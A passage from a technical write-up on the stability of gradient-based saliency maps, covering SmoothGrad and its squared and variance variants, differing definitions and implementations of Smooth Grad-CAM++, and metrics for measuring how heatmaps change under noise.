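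Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine by exp(−400²σ²/2). With σ = 0.01 the factor is exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so the exact average stays within about 0.001 of the overall trend's slope of 1. When the image noise is small, the variance of this average still grows in proportion to the input variance, as for any smooth map, but its standard deviation is about 3,000 times smaller than that of the raw slope.

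In practice, people estimate the exact average from n noisy copies. At this σ, the slopes of the copies span the whole range from −3 to 5, with a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8, so their mean has a standard error of about 2.8/√n.

| Slope reported | Typical distance from 1 |
|---|---|
| Raw slope | 2.8 |
| Average of 5 copies | 1.3 |
| Average of 50 copies | 0.4 |
| Exact average | 0.001 |

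With the recommended 50 copies, almost all the remaining error comes from finite sampling. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take 800 copies. The same square-root law holds for any network. If the gradient's length never exceeds L, the typical error of an n-copy average is at most L/√n.

Discussions of stability often confuse three kinds of noise. The first is the noise already in the image, whose variance is the input variance. SmoothGrad makes its copies from the noisy photograph, so every copy contains this noise, and averaging can make the map less sensitive to it but can't remove it from the photograph. The second is the noise that the method adds on purpose, whose scale σ sets how widely the score is blurred. The third is the sampling error, which is present even when the image is clean. Two runs on the same clean pixel with n = 50 would typically differ by almost 0.6.

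Fixing the random seed makes every run use the same 50 noise samples, so repeated runs give identical results, but the sampling error remains. The average of 50 fixed shifts of a cosine is another cosine with the same frequency, here with a typical amplitude of about 0.6 instead of 4. The reported slope still oscillates with that amplitude as x changes. Rerunning the method on an unchanged image with a fixed seed would not reveal this variation.

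### What the noise scale does

The same example shows how σ affects the exact average and the sampling error:

| σ | Swing of the exact average around 1 | Typical sampling error, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±4 | 0 |
| 0.001 | ±3.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 | ±0.54 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | ±0.001 | 0.4 |

Averaging has almost no effect when the noise level σ is much smaller than the scale of the wobble. A larger σ removes the wobble from the exact average, but the maps for the noisy copies then differ more from one another, so the sampling error rises with σ before levelling off.

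Too large a σ also removes variation that reflects real features. Suppose the score contained a slower wave, sin(20x), that reflected a real feature. A σ of 0.01 would keep 98% of its contribution to the slope, while a σ of 0.15 would keep only 1%. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this in terms of filters. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation in the score, and averaging over noisy copies damps it, so together they favour a middle band of frequencies that depends on σ. "Frequency" here means how fast the score changes as pixel values change, which need not correspond to fine detail in the picture.

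### Squares and variances

Two variants combine the noisy gradients differently. SmoothGrad-squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the original SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe the squared version, even though the released code uses it by default. Someone who runs that code may therefore get a different map from the one in the paper.

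For each pixel, the three methods are linked by a standard identity:

average of squares = (average)² + variance

In the one-pixel example, the exact values are 1 for SmoothGrad, 9 for SmoothGrad-squared and 8 for VarGrad. All three are stable, since they barely change with x, but they measure different things. SmoothGrad measures only the trend, VarGrad measures only the size of the wobble, and eight ninths of the SmoothGrad-squared value comes from the wobble. Averaging the absolute values of the slopes gives about 2.6.

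Hooker and colleagues observe that the mean gradient is often much smaller than the mean squared gradient, which explains why SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad maps look alike. To compare methods, they replaced the pixels that each one ranked highest with the average colour, in both training and test images, and retrained a ResNet-50 from scratch. A larger fall in accuracy suggests that the ranking found more important pixels. On Food 101, a set of food photographs, accuracy on unmodified images was 84.5%. After the replacement of 90% of the pixels, the results were as follows:

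| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% |
| Raw gradient | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% |

SmoothGrad did worse than both a random ranking and the raw gradient, while its two variants did far better. Part of the gap may come from signs, because SmoothGrad ranked strongly negative pixels last. Squaring a single gradient without averaging also helped, but the result only slightly beat the random ranking.

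The shape of the maps may also have helped. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) applied a Gaussian blur to finished maps, which improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the model, so clumped maps seem to score better on this test because of their shape.

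Mehrpanah and colleagues show that SmoothGrad-squared maps for ResNet-50 also change visibly with the noise scale σ, and argue that maps at different scales can contradict each other. They suggest choosing σ by a fixed rule or averaging the maps over many values of σ. They explain the changes by saying that more noise filters out rapid variation, as it does for signed gradients. The one-pixel example doesn't fit this explanation. Squares can't cancel, so their average stays at about 9 however large σ becomes. The maps do depend on σ, but filtering explains ordinary SmoothGrad better than SmoothGrad-squared.

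### The series of higher derivatives

A different analysis appears to contradict the idea that SmoothGrad smooths anything. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expand the average as a Taylor series. For a single pixel with slope g(x), the series is

E[ g(x + ε) ] = g(x) + (σ²/2) g″(x) + (σ⁴/8) g⁗(x) + …

The SmoothGrad average consists of the raw gradient plus terms involving higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues find no smoothing term among them, so they conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth.

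However, the smoothing comes from the full series rather than any one term. In the worked example at x = 0, with σ = 0.01, the series begins 5 − 32 + 128 − 341 and eventually converges to 1.001, which is the blurred gradient. Their result is better read as another way of writing the average than as evidence against the blurring explanation.

The series also requires the score to be differentiable many times. A ReLU network is linear between the points where its units switch on or off, so every term after the first would be zero, wrongly implying that averaging changes nothing. Seo and colleagues address this by noting that a smooth function can approximate a network. The blurred-score identity and the bound don't require this approximation.

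They also conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. This is true only in the sense that adding a constant to the gradient doesn't change VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies around the image. If the score in the example were 10x + 0.01 sin(400x), the trend would be ten times as steep, but VarGrad would still be 8. For a purely linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, the VarGrad map is blank even if some pixels affect the score a great deal.

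### How much real maps change with the settings

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how much SmoothGrad maps depend on n and σ. They used ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 networks, and versions of both trained adversarially, on images with small changes chosen to mislead the network. All four networks classified the 1,735 ImageNet test images correctly.

With σ fixed at 0.15, they compared the map for n = 50 with maps for n = 100, 200, 500 and 800. Their main measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. The supplementary materials for *SAM* give the averages:

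| Network | SSIM as n changes | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 68.9% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.96 | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 75.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.98 | 56.3% |

The exact average does not depend on n, so these differences reflect sampling error, mostly in the 50-copy map. For ordinary networks, 50 copies are too few for the map to settle. This doesn't really conflict with the advice of Smilkov and colleagues, who judged by eye. Bansal and colleagues agree that the maps may look stable, but the values of individual pixels still change.

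The choice of n, the number of noisy copies, affects conclusions drawn from the maps. When Bansal and colleagues used SmoothGrad to locate objects with ResNet-50, the average localisation error was 0.26, and the error for a given image varied with n, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Averages over a whole dataset hide this variation because changing n raises the error on some images and lowers it on others.

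Changing σ can alter a map even more, since it changes the function that the map describes. Bansal and colleagues compared maps at σ = 0.2 with maps at 0.1 and 0.3. The average rank correlation was 2.5 times as high for the adversarially trained GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. The SSIM for the ordinary ResNet-50 fell as low as 0.14. In one example, the ordinary network's maps became noisier as σ rose, although blurring should make them less noisy. Sampling error is a likely reason, because a larger σ can shrink the averaged gradient while the gradients of the individual copies still vary.

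Adversarial training also made the raw gradients more stable. Bansal and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each image and compared the gradients before and after. The average rank correlation was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03, so the noise almost completely changed their ranking of pixels. Smilkov and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect when they added random noise to the training images, which made the maps cleaner. Combining this with SmoothGrad worked better than either alone. A map's stability therefore depends heavily on the network as well as the method, although in the tests by Bansal and colleagues the more stable networks were 18 to 19 percentage points less accurate.

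In their last comparison, Bansal and colleagues found that the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary ResNet-50 grew more like the raw gradient of the adversarially trained one as the number of copies, n, rose from 0 to 800, with an SSIM up to 1.4 times as high. They warn that a user could wrongly conclude that the two networks work alike. The blurred-score identity probably explains this result. With more copies, the map comes closer to the gradient of the blurred score. The blurred score responds less to small pixel changes than the original score does, a property that adversarial training also aims for. The smoothed map may therefore make the ordinary network look more robust than it is.

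## What Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages

Smooth Grad-CAM++ applies the idea of SmoothGrad to Grad-CAM++, but the name now refers to two procedures. Omeiza and colleagues average derivatives over noisy copies of the input to set the channel weights. Later papers, and at least one program, instead compute a complete Grad-CAM++ heatmap for each copy and average the heatmaps. The two procedures can give quite different results. In a network like ResNet-50, averaging the derivatives usually has no effect.

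### From noisy copies to a heatmap

The method of Omeiza and colleagues has five steps:

1. Make n noisy copies of the image with noise scale σ, as in SmoothGrad.
2. For every copy, compute the first, second and third derivatives of Y_c with respect to each activation in the chosen layer.
3. Average each kind of derivative over the copies. Call the averages D̄₁, D̄₂ and D̄₃.
4. Compute a coefficient a_k(x, y) for each position from these averages, and from the coefficients a weight for each channel:

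w_k^c = Σ_{x,y} a_k(x, y) · ReLU( D̄₁(x, y) )

5. Combine the feature maps with these weights, as in Grad-CAM.

Step 4 uses the feature maps' totals T_k in the coefficients, and step 5 adds the maps themselves. Omeiza and colleagues give no formula for averaging the maps over the noisy copies, so the maps presumably come from the original image. If so, the copies affect the heatmap only through the weights, one per channel. They can change how much a whole feature map counts, but they can't remove a noisy patch from it.

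### The printed numerator

Grad-CAM++ has the second derivative in the numerator of its coefficient, so the averaged version should be

a_k(x, y) = D̄₂ / ( 2D̄₂ + T_k · D̄₃ )

Omeiza and colleagues print D̄₁ in the numerator instead. This looks like a slip, because the method should reduce to Grad-CAM++ when there is no noise, and with the printed numerator it doesn't. But Omeiza repeats the equation in a follow-up paper, *A Step Towards Exposing Bias in Trained Deep Convolutional Neural Network Models* (2019). It is unclear which form produced the published pictures.

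With Y_c = exp(S_c), the printed coefficient contains a factor of 1/g, where g is the derivative of the class score. Multiplying by the first derivative cancels g, so every position with a positive derivative contributes in proportion to 1/(2 + g·T_k), however small the derivative is. In the toy farmyard photograph, the comb channel had a weight of 2 for "hen" and an average activation of 1.5. If a third channel had the same activations but a weight of only 0.01, the correct formula would give the comb channel about 80 times the weight of the third channel, while the printed formula would give the third channel 2.5 times the weight of the comb channel.

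Fernandez's open-source library TorchCAM computes many kinds of CAM-style map. In *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient*, he restores the second derivative and labels the change a "personal correction" to the paper. The library's documentation, *Interpretability methods*, still includes the note about the numerator.

### Networks in which averaging derivatives changes nothing

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative of the class score with respect to a last-layer activation is the constant w_k^c/N. Write g for this constant and S_i for the class score of noisy copy i. The derivatives of exp(S_c) for that copy are exp(S_i) multiplied by g, g² and g³. Averaging over the copies replaces exp(S_i) by its mean, E:

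D̄₁ = E·g,  D̄₂ = E·g²,  D̄₃ = E·g³

With the correct numerator, E cancels in the coefficient, which is 1/(2 + g·T_k) as before. It survives only in the first derivative, so the channel weight is

E · ReLU(w_k^c) / ( 2 + w_k^c · F_k )

where F_k is again the average activation of the channel. This is the Grad-CAM++ weight times a factor that is the same for every channel, and rescaling the heatmap removes it.

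Suppose three noisy copies of the farmyard photograph have hen scores of 1.5, 2 and 2.4. The mean of their exponentials is 7.63, so the comb channel's weight is 0.4 × 7.63 = 3.05. Without noisy copies it would be 0.4 × exp(2) = 2.96. The wheel channel has a weight of zero in both cases, and the displayed heatmaps are identical.

The result holds for any number of copies and any noise scale. In such a network, Smooth Grad-CAM++ as originally defined produces the same map as Grad-CAM++, so it is equally sensitive to input variance. The common claim that it stays steady while ordinary maps get noisier is therefore false here, at least when compared with Grad-CAM++.

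This case is also ordinary. TorchCAM's documented example applies the method to the last block of ResNet-18, a network that ends this way. Processing the noisy copies takes several times as long and leaves the relative channel weights unchanged, apart from tiny numerical effects.

### Averaging finished heatmaps

In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that Smooth Grad-CAM++ computes a heatmap for each noisy copy of the input and averages the heatmaps. They say this makes explanations smoother and more stable. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) also describe averaging maps, but warn that it can suppress fine detail.

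This procedure does average the feature maps. If the channel weights are fixed and we leave out ReLU and rescaling, the average heatmap is

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k w_k · A_k^(i)(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · Ā_k(x, y)

where A_k^(i) is the feature map of copy i and Ā_k is the average over copies. It therefore changes the heatmap even in ResNet-50, where averaging derivatives does nothing.

Whether it makes the heatmap steadier depends on how the feature maps respond to noise. Suppose first that the value in one cell changes in proportion to the pixel errors, and let v be its gradient with respect to the pixels. The photograph already contains noise with standard deviation s, and the method adds noise with standard deviation σ to each copy. Averaging leaves the effect of the photograph's own noise untouched, and the added noise contributes a sampling error:

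variance of the averaged value = |v|² · ( s² + σ²/n )

The unsmoothed value has variance |v|²·s², so averaging makes this cell noisier. With s = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, averaging five copies raises its standard deviation by 34%, and averaging 25 copies raises it by 8%. Reusing the same noise samples for every image would turn the extra error into a constant offset.

Averaging helps when the response is not proportional. Rapid swings in an activation largely average out, as the slope's swings do in the one-pixel example. A real feature map probably contains both kinds of response, so the formula alone does not determine how much averaging heatmaps helps.

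### Networks in which the derivatives vary

Averaging derivatives has an effect where the derivatives depend on the input. They do in VGG-16 and at earlier layers of ResNet-50. They also do at ResNet-50's last layer if the map is computed from the probability instead of the class score.

The hidden unit from the earlier example has an input of 0.1 and adds 2 to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. If the added noise shifts its input by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the unit is on in about 69% of copies and contributes 1.38 on average. If noise in the photograph then lowers its input to −0.1, the average contribution falls to 0.62, whereas without averaging it would fall from 2 to 0. The method should have this steadying effect, though with only five copies the average has a typical sampling error of 0.4.

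Averaging derivatives can even work better than averaging heatmaps, because Grad-CAM++ uses ReLU to set negative derivatives to zero. Suppose the derivative at some position varies around zero between copies, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the position has no consistent effect on the class. Averaging heatmaps applies ReLU to each copy separately, so the position's false contribution averages 0.12 however many copies there are. If we average five derivatives before applying ReLU, the positive and negative values partly cancel, and the false contribution averages only 0.05.

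The exponential score partly undoes the benefit of averaging. It multiplies each copy's derivatives by exp(S_i), so copies with high class scores dominate the average. If five copies have scores of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, the first has 64% of the total weight, and the average is about as precise as an equal average of two copies.

In all these cases, the method still takes the feature maps from a single image. Smoothing can steady the channel weights in VGG-16, but it doesn't reduce the noise that reaches the heatmap through the feature maps.

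### The original evidence

Omeiza and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with five noisy copies and a σ of 0.3. They compared the maps by eye with those from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a few images. The new maps looked sharper to them and covered more of the object, such as the legs of a water bird and the body of a dog.

The Smooth Grad-CAM++ paper does not measure stability. It does not add noise to the image being explained or compare the maps before and after a disturbance, and it reports no numerical scores. Its stated aims are sharper maps, better localisation and the ability to inspect single feature maps and neurons. A method can achieve all of these and still produce maps that change with sensor noise.

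The noise scale is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify the range of the pixel values. A σ of 0.3 is almost a third of the range if the values run from 0 to 1, but about a thousandth if they run from 0 to 255, which would make the noisy copies nearly identical to the original.

Omeiza again relied on visual inspection in the follow-up paper, so Dagnaw and colleagues' claim of stability goes beyond what the original experiments tested. The follow-up paper lists as a limitation that there was no quantitative way to evaluate performance, but Selvaraju and colleagues had already measured how well Grad-CAM located objects. Later papers do compare the method with others numerically, mostly on measures other than stability.

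### What the software computes

Fernandez's TorchCAM (in a version dated 2020–2023) and *cam.py*, a separate script on GitHub, both implement Smooth Grad-CAM++, but they differ from the published equations and from each other.

| | Omeiza and colleagues | Fernandez (TorchCAM) | *cam.py* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity averaged | First, second and third derivatives | Squares and cubes of the gradient | Finished heatmaps |
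| First derivative in the channel weight | Average over copies | Last noisy copy only | Each copy's own |
| Default number of copies | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Default noise setting | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15, divided by the range of the input |

The default of zero copies in the original program means that it does no smoothing unless the user asks for it.

Fernandez uses the squares and cubes of the class score's gradient in place of the second and third derivatives. For a single image, this is the usual shortcut for an exponential score. Across several copies, the substitution also removes the factor exp(S_i), so every copy counts equally in the coefficients instead of a few dominating.

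The code's handling of the first derivative is a more serious departure. The code averages the squares and cubes, but multiplies the coefficients by the positive part of the gradient from only the last noisy copy. In VGG-16, the hidden unit from the earlier example would still add either 2 or 0 to that gradient, depending on one random draw. Increasing the number of copies, n, steadies the coefficients but not this factor, so it may not settle the map. In ResNet-18, the flaw makes no difference at the last layer, because the gradient is the same for every copy.

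*cam.py* computes a Grad-CAM++ map for each noisy copy from that copy's own feature maps, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and averages the results. Because of the rescaling, a copy with weak evidence for the class counts as much as a copy with strong evidence. If the user doesn't name a class, the script uses the class the network predicts for the first noisy copy for all the others too. If the photograph is ambiguous, the noise in that first copy can change the prediction, so that every map in the average is computed for the wrong class.

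The same noise setting can produce different amounts of noise in different programs. Software usually shifts pixel values and divides them by their typical spread before passing them to the network. In the TorchCAM example, that spread is about 0.225 for each colour. A picture that contains both the darkest and the brightest values then spans about 4.8 units, and the default σ of 0.3 corresponds to about 7% of the original pixel range. *cam.py* divides its setting of 0.15 by this span, which gives noise of only 0.7% of the original range. MONAI, a medical imaging library, multiplies by the span in its version of SmoothGrad, as Smilkov and colleagues intended, so the same setting of 0.15 would give about 16%, or 23 times as much noise.

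Heatmap averaging is also available in Captum, whose general-purpose *NoiseTunnel* tool runs another explanation method on noisy copies of the input and averages the finished results.

### Repeated runs and computing time

In the PyTorch forum thread *Feature visualization not repeateable using torchcam for a CNN classifier*, a user applied TorchCAM's Smooth Grad-CAM++ to an early layer of a ResNet that sorted pictures of sawn timber into two grades. The map looked completely different each time. Another member traced this to the random noise and suggested fixing the seed of the random number generator, but the user had already done so. Setting the seed once at the start makes a whole session repeatable, but successive calls within the session still draw different numbers. Switching to plain Grad-CAM solved the problem.

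This is one report, and it may involve more than ordinary sampling error. The other member suspected that the user had prepared the images incorrectly, and the user also had an old release of the library. Version 0.3.1 renamed the module the user had imported, and version 0.4.0 included a fix to Smooth Grad-CAM++, according to the release notes on Safety's *Torchcam* page. A study that uses this method should therefore report the software version as well as n, σ and the seed.

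The extra copies also take time. TorchCAM includes a benchmark on a laptop, with 224-by-224 images and 100 repetitions. These are the average times for ResNet-18, leaving out the initial pass of the image through the network:

| Method | Graphics processor | Main processor |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.7 ms | 41 ms |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.2 ms | 42 ms |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 34 ms | 239 ms |
| Score-CAM | 305 ms | 6,797 ms |

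Smooth Grad-CAM++ takes about six times as long as Grad-CAM++. The ratio is larger than four, the default number of copies, probably because each noisy copy needs its own pass through the network and the benchmark counts those passes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, 50 copies would take about 0.4 seconds on the graphics processor and 3 seconds on the main processor, which is acceptable for a single picture but slow for a large dataset.

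### Averages of other quantities

*SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) averages class scores instead of derivatives. It builds on Score-CAM, which weights channels by the class scores of masked images. SS-CAM adds Gaussian noise to either the feature map or the masked image, repeats this 10 or 35 times, and averages the scores. The final sum still uses the original feature maps, so this averaging also steadies only the weights. Unlike averaged derivatives, these scores can change with the noise even in ResNet-50, because SS-CAM puts complete images through the network.

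Wang and colleagues set σ to 2. In TorchCAM's implementation, the masks run from 0 to 1, so the typical noise is twice that range. They found that maps were noisy when σ was low, and expected a high σ to make the maps for different classes too similar to be useful. The method is also slow. With 512 channels and 35 repetitions, one heatmap takes 17,920 passes through the network.

IS-CAM uses no random noise, so repeated runs give the same map. It multiplies the masked image by a series of brightness factors and averages the class scores. Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation* calculates each factor by adding the current step to the total of the previous ones. With the default ten steps, the factors run from 0.1 to 5.5 and six of them exceed 1, so most of the scores come from images brighter than the masked image itself. Such a series is usually meant to move gradually from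 a blank image to the full one.

Integrated Grad-CAM is similar but works with gradients. Pham (2023) explains in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* that the method replaces the gradient terms of Grad-CAM with terms based on integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. This path covers much larger changes than SmoothGrad's noise does, but only in one direction, so it doesn't sample the many small random changes that a noisy camera could produce.

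Sahar and colleagues take a different approach with ADAPT-CAM, which makes no noisy copies. Their complaint is that most existing methods apply the same fixed settings to every image. For each channel, ADAPT-CAM computes the sum of squared gradients, E_k, and a curvature term, Q_k, which reflects how quickly the gradient changes around the current activations. It then multiplies the channel's contribution by approximately

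( 1 + λ · Q_k / E_k )^(−p)

A channel whose gradient changes quickly therefore counts for less. SmoothGrad averages unreliable gradients, whereas ADAPT-CAM gives them less weight. It estimates λ and p from each image, and also uses the image to choose how wide an area to compare when measuring local contrast and how fast the weights of lower-ranked channels should fall. ADAPT-CAM uses gradients of the class probability, so they depend on the image even at the last layer of ResNet-50. The curvature there comes entirely from the softmax, because the class score is linear in the activations.

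When settings adapt to the image, input noise can also change the heatmap through those settings. For example, the width of the comparison area is an odd number of grid cells, so a slight change in the image can make it jump from 3 to 5. The main comparisons by Sahar and colleagues measure how the predicted probability changes when parts of the image are removed or restored, so they do not show how often such jumps occur under noise.

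## How the stability of a heatmap is measured

Omeiza and colleagues judged their maps by eye, but a claim about stability requires a measurement. The usual test is to compute a heatmap for an image, perturb the image slightly, compute a second heatmap and compare the two. Averaging the results over many images gives a score for the method. The test leaves several choices open, and these can change which method looks more stable.

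### Choices that affect the result

Perturbation sizes are hard to compare between papers, because some papers limit the change in each pixel value and others limit the total distance between the two images. A limit of 0.1 per value allows clearly visible noise. When the limit of 0.1 applies to the total distance, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph, the typical change is only 0.00026 per value, about a fifteenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

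Many measures count only perturbed images that keep their original predicted class, so it makes no difference whether the map is computed for the current predicted class or the original one. But because strong noise changes the prediction for many photographs, the score at high noise comes from the images that are easiest for the network to classify, and it may understate how quickly maps deteriorate.

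The measured stability also depends on how the maps are processed before they are compared. Dividing each map by its largest value removes any overall change in brightness. Enlarging the maps from 7 by 7 to 224 by 224 pixels can multiply the straight-line distance between them by up to 32, because there are about a thousand times as many values to add up.

### The largest change near an image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how much the map changes relative to the image. Write M(x) for the map of image x, and |·| for the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

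L(x) = max over x′ near x of |M(x′) − M(x)| / |x′ − x|

An L of 3 means that, for some image near x, the map changes three times as much as the image does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no target value and use L only to compare methods. The comparison requires maps on the same scale, since doubling every value in a method's maps doubles L.

Finding the maximum requires a search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per example, or 40 for slower methods, and the computation limited them to a few large photographs. In one case, the search found a nearly indistinguishable copy of a photograph of a bull mastiff. A ResNet classifier gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other, but the two pixel-gradient maps looked very different.

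Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a distance r of the image:

S(x) = max over |x′ − x| ≤ r of |M(x′) − M(x)|

The largest change within distance r is at most r times the largest ratio in the same neighbourhood. It is finite whenever the map's values are bounded, but the largest ratio may still be infinite. An example is the hidden unit described earlier, which adds 2 to a gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. If moving the image by some distance can change the unit's input by the same amount, the ratio just past the point where the unit switches is 2/0.1 = 20 for an input of 0.1 and 2,000 for an input of 0.001. The largest change is 2 in both cases, as long as r is large enough to reach that point.

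*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) explains that a limit on maximum sensitivity still allows the map to jump, whereas a limit on the ratio forces the map to approach the original as the perturbation shrinks. The drawback of limiting the ratio is that the map must stay nearly the same under every tiny perturbation, including those that change the prediction.

Both measures describe the worst perturbation a search can find, so an average over random noise is more relevant to the claim about Smooth Grad-CAM++. Dividing the change in the map by the size of the perturbation can also hide the effect, because for small noise the ratio stays about the same even as the map gets noisier. A direct test of the claim would plot the change itself against the noise level for both methods.

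### Change relative to the network

A map may change because the network has started to work differently, even if its prediction is the same. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change in that case. They propose three relative measures, all restricted to perturbed inputs with the same predicted class. Relative input stability is

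RIS(x) = max over x′ of |(M(x′) − M(x)) / M(x)| / max( |(x′ − x) / x|, ε_min )

The inner divisions apply to each element separately, so the measure compares percentage changes. The small constant ε_min keeps the outer denominator from getting too close to zero. Relative representation stability replaces the percentage change in the input with the percentage change in the network's internal activations, and relative output stability replaces it with the plain difference in the class scores. Despite their names, higher values of all three measures mean less stability.

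These percentages are a problem for CAM-style maps, which contain exact zeros after ReLU. The displayed hen map of the toy farmyard photograph has the values 1, 0, 0.375 and 0. If noise raises one of the zeros to 0.01, the percentage change is infinite, though the difference is invisible. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures only on tabular data about credit, bail and income, so applying them to heatmaps requires changing the formula.

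Stability can instead be measured with plain differences, as the ratio of the change in the original CAM to the change in the feature maps it is built from. The map value at each position is wᵀA, so its change can't exceed the length of w times the length of the change in A. The ratio therefore has a fixed upper limit, however noisy the photograph. This measure attributes all the noise in the map to the network, so CAM looks stable even if its heatmaps vary a great deal.

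Whether that verdict is right depends on what the map is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see everything that influences the output, including background noise. Someone trying to understand the subject matter needs to see the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

### Scores for comparing two maps

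All these measures need some way to compute the difference between two maps. Four kinds of score are common:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding cells.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of the two maps.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the cells from brightest to darkest.
- Top-region overlap selects the brightest cells in each map and divides the number selected in both by the number selected in either.

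The first is 0 for identical maps, and the others are 1. *COSE* gives the formula for SSIM as

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2q + C₂) / ( (μ² + μ′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂) )

where μ and μ′ are the averages of the two maps, v and v′ their variances and q their covariance. The constants C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.03 keep the denominator away from zero.

The scores can disagree even on a map of four cells with the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. One perturbation halves every value, giving 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Another swaps the two highest values, giving 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

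| Score | Every value halved | Brightest two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.075 | 0.020 |
| SSIM | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Overlap of the single brightest cell | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap of cells above 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Halving the map counts as a larger change than swapping under MSE, SSIM and the fixed threshold, but as no change under rank correlation and peak position. If we first divide each map by its maximum, the halved map becomes identical to the original and scores perfectly on every measure. The swapped map still differs from the original, with an SSIM of 0.83.

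The same conflict appears with real explanations. Sarkar and colleagues show one heatmap whose most important regions changed order although the normalised pixel-by-pixel distance was small, and another whose regions kept almost the same order although the distance was large. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), which compares explanation methods on tabular data, SHAP was the most robust by the local Lipschitz estimate, but LPI was the most robust by scores based on the five most important features.

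SSIM as printed in *COSE* can give a moderate score even when a small highlight moves to a different place. If two maps are black except for one fully bright spot each, covering 1% of the picture, and the spots don't overlap, their SSIM is 0.60 because C₂ is larger than the variances. A pituitary tumour on a brain scan is about the size of such a spot. Rank correlation can be too sensitive, because ReLU leaves many cells tied at zero, and invisible noise can break the ties and reshuffle most of the ranking.

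Sarkar and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing the photograph into regions of similar appearance and ranking the regions by their average brightness in the heatmap. They compare two rankings by rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) · O_d

where O_d is the share of regions that the two top-d lists have in common, and p = 0.9. Top ranks count most. Swapping the first two regions lowers the score by 0.1, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by about 0.005. If software stops the sum after the last region, the score also depends on the number of regions. Two identical rankings of ten regions would then score only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65.

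### Repeated runs on the same image

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much a method's results vary between runs on an unchanged input. They run the method 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's importance, and compute how well each pair of distributions separates, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair separates by at least a chosen threshold.

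Their experiments used tables of data, but the idea also applies to the sampling error of a smoothed heatmap. If two cells average 0.7 and 0.6, and each has Gaussian variation between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, their separation is 0.81. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the separation falls to 0.55 and the order of the cells is less certain.

Plain Grad-CAM and smoothed methods with a fixed random seed give the same map in every run, so any two cells with different values separate perfectly. The measure can therefore complement a perturbation test but not replace it.

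### Maps that never change

A method that produces the same heatmap for every image would pass any pure stability test, because M(x′) − M(x) would always be zero. Yeh and colleagues call such an explanation vacuous and note that it gets the best possible score on their own sensitivity measure. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) gives the same warning about a version of the measure based only on which features are in the top 20%.

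Yeh and colleagues respond by adding a measure of faithfulness, which they call infidelity:

INFD = E[ ( I · M(x) − (S_c(x) − S_c(x − I)) )² ]

Here I is a substantial change to the image, such as removing a random square, and I · M(x) is the map's predicted change in the class score. A fixed blob predicts these changes badly, so it has high infidelity. But the formula requires one importance value per pixel value, in units of the class score. Rescaling a heatmap to run from 0 to 1 removes those units, which limits the use of infidelity for CAM-style maps.

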